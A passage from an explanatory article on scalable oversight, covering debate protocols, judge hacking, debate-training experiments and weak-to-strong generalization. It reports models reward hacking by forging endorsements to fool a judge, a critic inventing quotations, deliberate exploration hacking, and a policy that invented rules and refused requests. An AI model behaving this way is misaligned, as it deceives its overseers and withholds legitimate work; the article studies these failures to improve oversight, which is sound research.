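Irving and colleagues used these classes to compare debate with an unopposed proof. Here H is the judge's procedure, which runs in polynomial time, and q is the question. A single model can establish ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some evidence x satisfies the judge, by offering such an x. This covers the questions in NP. If Bob may reply with y, Alice can win only if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that she has evidence that satisfies the judge whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another quantifier, alternating between ∃ and ∀. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with ideal play can settle every question in PSPACE.

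One example is counting the primes below an enormous number. A judge who can only test one number at a time cannot check Alice's total directly. In a debate, Alice also gives the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. They keep halving the disputed range until it contains a single number, which the judge can test.

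"Ideal play" assumes that both debaters find the best possible move at every turn, however much computation it takes, and that training teaches them to do so. The proof also replaces the human judge with a procedure that never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect learned models to solve everything in PSPACE. The result is useful because it shows that, in principle, a judge can train a model on questions too hard for the judge to answer alone.

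A newer paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), bounds how much the judge has to read. Alice writes out a whole calculation, and Bob names one place where it goes wrong. If the calculation is a circuit of s logic gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob named, then three more to check Alice's values there. For a circuit of about a billion gates, the total is 33 bits. The same method works on the judge's own reasoning, because Alice can write that out too and let Bob look for errors in it. So if a debate can settle a question at all, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. No protocol can do much better when the answer depends on every part of the question. These bounds again assume all-powerful debaters, and they don't measure how long a person might need to understand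 the disputed step.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano ran debates in which people argued and judged, and in 2020 they described a serious obstacle, the obfuscated argument, in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that both sides know one part is wrong but neither can find it.

In the standard example, Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it is not prime but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. To expose her, Bob has to choose a range that does contain one, then a smaller range within it, and so on until he has in effect factored the number. Much of the encryption on the internet has relied on such factoring being infeasible.

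In the 1,024-step calculation, Bob won because he could work out the correct values himself. If he could only guess each time which half contained the mistake, he would reach it in one debate out of 1,024. His failure to find a flaw would then be almost no evidence that Alice is right. The judge also cannot take Bob's word that a flaw exists somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

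Factoring is an extreme case because Bob makes no progress unless he finds a factor. If Alice recommended a supplier for the ovens, Bob could search for longer and perhaps find a cheaper one. But models may also base conclusions on patterns spread over more data than either debater could re-examine, and an error in those conclusions might be as hard to find as a factor.

### Writing the argument out in full

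One reply is to make Alice write down every step of her argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, assumed that an argument consists of steps that a person could judge one at a time. Alice gives the complete argument, Bob picks a step, and the judge checks it. Bob can go through all the steps in turn, so Alice cannot hide a mistake. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. Honesty is the better strategy even if the dishonest side has far more computing power, and the honest side needs only slightly more effort than it takes to produce the argument. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it saves effort for both the judge and the honest debater.

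This condition is demanding. A model may reach a conclusion in a thousand steps that make sense only to the model, and each step would take a thousand more to justify to a person. Alice would then have to write out a million steps. For a large software change, the coding model would need to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. The original game avoided this work by expanding only the parts in dispute.

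### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) keeps the step-by-step narrowing but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and does not have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate as the standard. If Alice named the direction correctly, she earns more the further Bob's estimate was from that standard.

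Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true subclaim, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw. Bob can also make each estimate depend on the answers before it, which lets him express that one of the ten must be false.

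Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, on average over many questions, an honest Bob can match any dishonest Alice in this game without using much more computation than she does. They also proved that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that slightly different probabilities for the subclaims would only slightly change the conclusion. Stability is a normal requirement for evidence. For example, scientists who combine many studies often drop each one in turn to see whether the result holds.

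If a true argument is unstable, Alice may lose although she is right. The judge then misses a correct answer but does not accept a false one, so the paper says stability is needed for usefulness and not for safety. The judge could still accept a false answer, however, if an argument only appears stable. Alice can make an argument stable by supporting each claim with many independent pieces of evidence, but the game includes no check that they are independent. Ten findings that share one hidden assumption would look stable and could all be wrong together.

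Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a million for ten subclaims and a trillion for twenty, so Alice has to split her claims into a few parts at a time.

### Penalising arguments that hang by a thread

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem, in which Bob may either object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors or pick one of her subclaims to examine.

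Their example is a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must have misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. Checking a random paper from the two-thirds she counted in favour will therefore expose her with probability at least (1/6) / (2/3), or one in four. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one mistake would reverse the result. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he objects and Alice loses.

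*Fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ, extends this idea to any way of combining subclaims. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of the weights. Bob picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to their weights, so if errors have overturned the conclusion, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. For the two-thirds majority, ρ is about 4. For 50 papers out of 99 it is 50, and for a proof that needs all 1,000 of its steps it is 1,000.

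When a debate goes through d levels of subclaims, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is one in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95 per cent chance of catching Alice at least once. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking the whole tree would mean judging 970,299 final questions.

This guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. It applies to each question rather than to an average, and Bob can use the same strategy whatever Alice does, whereas the estimator's strategy must be fitted to hers. Bob also doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, only how the subclaims depend on each other.

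Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking for answers needs on the order of ρ^d judgements to settle the question, so no such protocol can do substantially better. The figures in *Debate is efficient with your time* are much smaller because they count only what the judge reads after an all-powerful Bob has located the error, while Li and colleagues also count the questions Bob has to ask to locate it.

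So debate theory now addresses obfuscation for conclusions that rest on a broad base of evidence, but not for those that depend on every step in a long chain. Many practical questions are of the second kind. If Brazil bans ovens without a particular certificate, the memo's recommendation may depend on whether the oven maker can get one, and more evidence about demand would not reduce that dependence. Alice could still gather several independent sources about the certificate. Li and colleagues mention another approach, by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), that needs no second debater. It requires either that the result survives errors in a small share of the human judgements or that those judgements have a particular algebraic structure.

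### What a developer would still have to show

Even a perfect debate game would not make a trained model safe. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system will not cause unacceptable harm in a particular use. The sketch covers a model that does AI research inside a company. The model works in an offline data centre for, say, twelve hours and returns a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

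The sketch makes four claims: (1) training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play; (2) a model that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers; (3) its error rate does not rise once it is in use; and (4) errors this rare cannot cause a disaster in this setting. The theorems about debate protocols mainly support the second claim, and only if the human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they judge in debates.

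The first claim requires training to find the strategies that the theorems describe. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that models they trained on the prover-estimator game settled on degenerate strategies instead. A model might also avoid good moves deliberately, for example by never using a counterargument that it does not want people to learn about. Training cannot reinforce a move that the model never tries. UK AISI calls this avoidance *exploration hacking* and asks for evidence that the model has not passed up large rewards. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's rewards barely fall, that is evidence against exploration hacking. UK AISI says that nobody yet has a robust way to obtain such evidence.

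Online training, which continues while the model is in use, supports the third claim. Debates keep testing the model's answers and actions, and developers regularly retrain it on the results. This should prevent the model from behaving well in training and differently afterwards, but it corrects mistakes only after they happen. The fourth claim therefore limits the method to low-stakes settings, where serious damage would take many bad decisions. Research in a sealed data centre may qualify, but control of a weapon would not. UK AISI does not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

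### Steering the judge towards a mistake

All these protocols end with a person answering a small question, and most of the proofs assume that the answer is right. Random errors tend to average out. Systematic errors are more dangerous in a debate than in ordinary RLHF, because the debaters influence which question the judge answers. If the consultant is certain that the repealed tariff still applies and distrusts the law Alice quotes, Bob can win debates about Brazil by steering them to the tariff.

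Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this *judge hacking*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors can let a dishonest debater win a recursive debate. A low average error rate offers little protection. Suppose a judge would be wrong on 100 of 10,000 possible final questions, or 1 per cent. If trained debaters end half their debates on those 100 questions, half the verdicts will be wrong.

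UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a protocol for a judge who is wrong on at most a known fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose any set of questions, up to a fraction ε of them, and overrule the judge on that set. To stop him from changing the set to suit each argument, a frozen copy of Bob decides which questions belong to it. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold whichever such set contained the judge's errors.

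It is hard to decide what ε should be a fraction of. If it is a fraction of the questions people usually answer, debaters may concentrate on unusual questions where the judge does much worse. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters reach, but they still have to find out how often people get those wrong. They could pay teams of experts to answer a sample more carefully. A reader of the proposal raised a further problem with narrow subjects. All the judgements relevant to one question may make up less than ε of the total, so Bob could overrule all of them and defeat a true claim.

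In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, and Voudouris and colleagues now argue that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking. A majority is more accurate than a single judge when judges err independently and are usually right. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven 92 per cent.

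Shared errors limit juries as they limit votes among assistants, and *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much. If K judges are equally accurate and their errors have correlation c, the variance of the panel's error is (1 + (K − 1)c) / K times that of a single judge. With a correlation of 0.5, the panel's variance is always more than half that of a single judge, however many judges are added. The best three-model jury in that study was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. In a first test of juries in debates, Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from enlarging panels from three judges to seven.

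A larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict on a question that most people get wrong. If each judge has a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote of three judges is right 35 per cent of the time, and a vote of eleven only 25 per cent. A diverse jury should leave fewer such questions for a dishonest debater to find, but the debater will be more likely to win on those that remain.

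## What happens when models are trained or judged by debate

Most early experiments tested whether reading a debate helped a judge pick the right answer. They usually compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one person or model argues for an answer and nobody argues back. More recent experiments train models on the judge's verdicts, as originally proposed.

### Early gains from hidden information

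In these early experiments, debate worked best when the debaters could read something that the judge could not. According to the history by Carro and colleagues, short debates about stories did not make judges more accurate in 2022. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a story hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues showed that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. But that same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer alone.

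A debater who quotes the right passage gives the judge new evidence, even if nobody exposes a flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes a similar point about these studies, noting that debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates about stories against copies of itself. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts of the stories that the debaters quoted. Training the debaters made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, even though the training used no correct answers. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

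Refutation seems to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time after a debate and 68 per cent after a single consultancy. But it was right 75 per cent of the time when it read two consultancies side by side, one for each answer, although neither consultant had seen the other's case. One-round debates, which left no chance to reply, worked as well as two-round debates. The debaters did learn to quote more, and their speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words after training.

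### Training against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a training experiment that hid nothing from the judge. They used competition-style mathematics problems, so they could compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers.

Alice writes a solution. Bob reads it and writes a critique. The judge then reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Neither player's private thinking has a length limit, but Bob loses reward if his visible critique exceeds 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles, and training on either role updates the same weights. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never change.

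In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. Bob may even lie, as long as the pressure makes Alice's answers better.

Kenton and colleagues compared this policy with two others, one trained on the same judge's verdicts without a critic and one trained on the correct answers. The table gives each policy's peak accuracy on new problems. The judge model itself solved 66.7 per cent of those problems.

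| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | PGR with judge-only training as the floor | PGR with the judge's own score as the floor (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 72.6% | 0% | 56% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% | 45% | 76% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 100% | 100% |

Kenton and colleagues report that adding a critic closed 45 per cent of the gap left by judge-only training, or (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63). Measuring from the judge's own score of 66.70 instead shows how far each policy moved past its judge. By that measure, debate training recovers 76 per cent of the gap, or (74.74 − 66.70) / (77.30 − 66.70), and judge-only training recovers 56 per cent.

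The policy started slightly below the judge and in both cases improved enough to solve more problems than the judge. Most of that improvement came without debate. It is also unclear how much either policy learned from the judge's verdicts, because the comparison did not include a policy trained on random rewards, which can sometimes bring out abilities a model already has.

The 45 per cent figure is uncertain because it is a share of a gap only 4.7 points wide, and the ceiling comes from a single training run. The figure would be 37 per cent if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57 per cent if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9 per cent, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

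More importantly, the judge-only policy's accuracy fell after its peak as training continued, while the debate policy's accuracy stayed near its best. The researchers could find each peak only because they had the correct answers, which a developer training a model to write market-entry memos would not have.

### How the judge lost track of the truth

To follow the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. Where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects, the coefficient is

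(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose a policy gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.52. Later in training, the policy still gets 70 right, but the judge now accepts 68 of the correct answers and 25 of the wrong ones. The policy's average reward rose from 0.70 to 0.93. The judge's accuracy fell only from 80 to 73 per cent, but the coefficient fell by about half, to 0.25.

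In judge-only training, the coefficient fell steadily while the reward rose. Alice had learned to impersonate Bob or the judge in comments she added to her solutions. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30 per cent complete, and almost all did by 60 per cent. The judge's own evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one of these problems, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile, one at a time and in order, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first. It may arrive earlier or later, and the correct answer is 704. Her solution ended with imaginary reviews, including "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy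 win". The judge repeated her reasoning and voted for her.

When Alice faced a real critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and she did not develop the same habit. Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly why debate had this effect. One likely reason is that a forged endorsement from Bob does little to persuade the judge if the real Bob then objects. Bob could also direct the judge back to the mathematics. In one debate, Alice's method for minimising an expression required a cubic equation to have three positive roots at the value she had chosen. Bob replied in a few sentences that it had only one real root there, and the judge voted against her.

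Tricks that fool a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A forged endorsement works on almost any problem, unlike a method for counting typing orders. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the policy trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The judge-only policy's reward dropped less on new problems.

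### Why the critic needs a word limit

Early runs did not limit the length of Bob's critiques, which grew much longer. He won almost every debate because the judge tended to favour longer text, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. Bob also has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any objection he might make. If he wins every debate, all of Alice's attempts get about zero reward whether they are right or wrong, so she has nothing to learn from.

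Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this collapse and led to similar peak accuracy. They did not make Bob honest, though. His default instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But every vote for Alice lowered his reward, so by the end he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capitals to insist that her solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

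The limit may also keep useful criticism from the judge. A debater can explain in a hundred words that a cubic has the wrong number of roots, but may need more to show that a memo's sales forecast depends on three assumptions that cannot all be true.

Longer critiques would help only if the judge could use them. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or may have changed too rarely in response to its arguments.

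Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a Qwen3 model and easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. This can happen because training favours correct solutions as long as the judge still accepts them more often than wrong ones, so rising accuracy does not prove that the debates are sound.

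Kenton and colleagues think the difference in difficulty matters. The Qwen3 model could already solve and judge most of the easier problems, and they suggest this is why Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. The Gemini policy still had to learn to solve its harder problems and to criticise solutions.

### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

To test debate with a larger gap between judge and policy, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to under 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Judge-only training led to reward hacking very quickly. A critique slowed the judge's decline, and letting Alice reply to the critique slowed it further. With the reply, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. The reply had given no advantage with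 the normal judge.

The debates were poor. Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice replied with accusations and text in capital letters. Her solutions still improved, and the judge went back to examining the mathematics. It probably helped that Alice now answered Bob's false claims.

The researchers also tried instructing Alice to hide an error in the solution and give a wrong final answer. At first Alice followed the instruction, and sometimes revealed it by writing that the answer was supposed to be wrong. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice's peak accuracy was similar to that of a normally instructed policy. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. Kenton and colleagues say this is a mild test. A prompt that conflicts with the reward is much easier to train away than a goal that a model has learned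 to conceal.

Two simpler remedies failed, and neither added anyone with a reason to look for mistakes. Hacking happened faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it scored them one at a time. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her performance later fell sharply.

### When a critic helps

A critic can improve the reward only if it notices mistakes that the judge would miss and the judge uses what it says. Elasky and colleagues call this a *usable advantage*. They tested it with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and criticised answers to programming problems or grid puzzles, and the weaker model judged them. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer unopposed.

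They measured the judge's performance by averaging two F1 scores, one for recognising correct answers and one for recognising wrong ones. They also read samples of the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself instead of summarising the arguments.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
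|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 points, within the noise | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 points, within the noise | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections hardly changed. This improvement is valuable for training because it widens the difference in reward between right and wrong answers.

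In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge checked less when it had a critic, and relayed the critic's objection instead of evaluating it. All five models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage did not predict when debate would help.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The critic lacked an advantage in the same pairs in which the judge did no checking, so the experiment cannot show whether either problem alone would have undermined the debate. The gains also depend on the prompt. Simpler instructions for the judge reduced the first pair's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues measured only the quality of the verdicts and did not train a policy on them.

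Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the pairs that benefited, full debates and debates with only opening statements led to the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. For judges that check answers themselves, one independent critique may be enough.

### Does the critic have to learn?

Debate is supposed to work because both sides improve together. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this without changing any model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every solution with each of its critiques. The researchers imitated training the solver by selecting the solutions that scored best (best-of-n selection). They could separately imitate training the critic by selecting the most damaging critiques.

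On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the solutions' scores but lowered their accuracy. With ordinary critiques added, the selected solutions were more accurate. Selecting the strongest critiques as well made almost no difference on average, but the main experiments used only 28 questions and could not rule out a small benefit.

Stronger critiques helped on some questions, usually when the critic found a case that broke the program. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching path. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and found no error, and the judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic cited a path of three points, starting in the middle, where the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. That verdict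 was correct, but it relied on a critique that wrongly gave the answer as 4. The answer is 5: one step to reach the first end, then four more on average to reach the other.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that fixed critics did no better than using the judge alone, and concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. The methods may explain the difference. Best-of-n selection starts afresh on each question, so Alice cannot carry a trick from one question to the next. In reinforcement learning she can, and a fixed critic may be as exploitable as a fixed judge.

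A reply from Alice also had mixed effects in Arcadia Alignment's experiments. It improved accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. For the proofs, using the extra words for Alice's private thinking worked better than debating. The judge normally answered with one word, without reasoning. This could make replies more useful, as they were for the weakened Gemini judge, but letting Arcadia's judge reason on the programming problems changed little. The value of a second exchange probably depends on the task as well as the judge.

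### A more complicated game that did not train

The experiments with Alice and Bob used a much simpler game than theorists recommend for arguments with well-hidden flaws. Guan and Hou attempted the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which one model splits a claim into subclaims and the other estimates the probability that each is true. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long stories. Stronger language models decided whether the final subclaims were true.

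The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent in the 1B runs, with no clear upward trend. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its probabilities barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3B model, the prover offered subclaims that were barely related to the original claim, and the estimator gave them all about a 50 per cent chance of being true.

Guan and Hou conclude that a game with good incentives can still be hard to learn, and say their results do not refute the protocol. They also argue that the problem is not just one of scale, but their evidence for that is weak. The prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment does not show what behavior the incentives produce. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the final verdicts were noisy. The experiment also did not test the protocol on hidden flaws, the problem it was designed to solve. It does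 show that a model must be able to split a claim into sensible parts before this kind of training can start.

### People and models as judges

The training experiments all used models as judges. To compare models with people, Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They chose participants so that about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, one true and one false.

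Among people who read a debate and judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy barely changed, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, among people who instead questioned a consultant arguing for one side. This supports debate, though less strongly than the 16-point rise suggests. The 507 judgements cover five procedures, and the percentages imply that only 92 people read a debate and judged alone. They also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, which is within the margin of error by a simple calculation.

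Combining people's judgements worked better still. A vote weighted by each person's confidence was right 65.3 per cent of the time after a debate, up from 45.8 per cent before. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. When the researchers kept only the judgements people were at least 85 per cent confident in, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent, but they had to discard almost three-quarters of the answers.

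Debate had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the larger models already had the relevant facts, so debate could add little, and half of each debate argued for a falsehood.

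This makes it risky to assume that a model judge will respond to debate as a person would. The setting also differs from the Google DeepMind experiment in ways that may have hurt the judges' performance. Here one debater always had to defend the false statement, whereas in the DeepMind experiment Alice could choose her own answer and Bob only had to attack it.

### Settings for an uncheckable task

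Suppose a developer wants to use debate to train a policy that writes market-entry memos. A sensible first step is to test whether the critic has an advantage over the judge that the judge can use. Besides having experts check the judge alone, the developer can have them check the critic alone and the judge after it reads the critic. If the critic is no better than the judge, or the judge simply repeats the critic's claims, training on their debates is unlikely to help much.

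If the test goes well, one short critique is a reasonable starting point. If the judge cannot analyse the memo alone, a reply from the policy is worth trying. The critic should probably learn alongside the policy, with a limit on critique length. This takes longer than judge-only training. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions.

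The word limit needs particular care because a real memo is longer than a competition solution and its faults may take longer to explain. The developer could test several limits and read the debates for signs that the critic is winning by emphasis, such as capital letters. Longer critiques might work with a judge that can look up sources, because it could check a claim about a tariff instead of reacting to the emphasis.

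Nobody has yet shown that debate training works on tasks whose outputs cannot be checked directly. In the mathematics experiments, every solution had a definite answer, and a single error could settle the debate. But a critic of the oven maker's memo can always find something to dispute, such as the choice of competitors or the allowance for exchange rates, and the judge has to decide whether it matters. A model trained this way might learn to write memos that are hard to attack because they recommend nothing definite.

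Success is also harder to measure without known correct answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge in place of those answers. That would reveal some failures, but the policy that learned to invent rules and refuse requests also fooled judges much stronger than itself. Expert checks are safer, though they would be least reliable on the memos whose reasoning the experts could not follow.

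## Drawing out what a model knows with weak labels or none

Critics and debates are meant to make the judge's verdicts more reliable. Another line of research uses a weak judge, or none, and relies on what the policy learned in pretraining, when it was trained only to predict text. A model trained on customs notices, trade magazines and thousands of business plans may already be able to tell sound advice about Brazil from bad advice. But pretraining does little to make it use that ability when someone asks for a memo, because most of the memos it was trained on were ordinary. If the model already has the ability, supervision only has to indicate that it should be used, and a poor supervisor might manage that. Researchers call drawing out an existing ability in this way *elicitation*.

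### Small models supervising large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known test of this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024, first released in 2023). Nobody could yet study people supervising superhuman models, so they used small models in place of the people and models up to GPT-4 in place of the superhuman ones. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, with some mistakes. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels, and another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the fraction of the gap between the small model's score and the score with perfect supervision that the large model closes when trained on the small model's labels.

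Training rewarded the large model only for matching the small model's labels, including the mistakes, yet the large model outperformed the small one in almost every pairing. A likely reason is that the large model already represented the distinction that the labels roughly followed. Suppose the small model labels memos "sound" or "unsound" and is right 75 per cent of the time. If the large model can already tell sound memos from unsound ones, the quickest way for it to fit most of the labels is to judge whether each memo is sound. To fit the other 25 per cent, it would have to learn the small model's particular mistakes.

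| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning on weak labels | Most helpful addition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on ethics, common sense and so on | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence term, which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap was small | A chain of models, each labelling for a larger one |
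| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra text prediction on the conversations, which raised PGR by about 10 to 20 per cent |

The confidence term rewards the large model for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. It had little effect or did some harm when the two models were close in size. None of the additions worked on every task. Of these tasks, predicting people's preferences is the closest to judging a memo, and it had the poorest results.

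### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited weak labels and enough training, the large model would reproduce the small one's answers exactly, and PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw this begin within a single pass through the data. When the gap between the models was wide, the large model's accuracy often rose and then fell during training. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language questions and 5 on the preference task, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

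The large models also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some mistakes. Larger models copied fewer, which is encouraging, but this may not hold for human supervisors. GPT-4 had never been trained to imitate a smaller GPT model, whereas much of pretraining trains a model to predict what people will write. Such a model may learn to predict what a consultant would say about a memo as easily as it learns to judge whether the memo is sound. The consultant's random errors would matter little, as in reinforcement learning, but a model could learn to predict her mistaken belief about the repealed tariff.

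The answers to the language questions may also have been too easy to elicit, since GPT-4's pretraining data probably included similar questions. To check this, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier to supervise models that had learned from images without labels. PGR was still between 0.4 and 0.6, so the effect doesn't depend on having seen similar questions before.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

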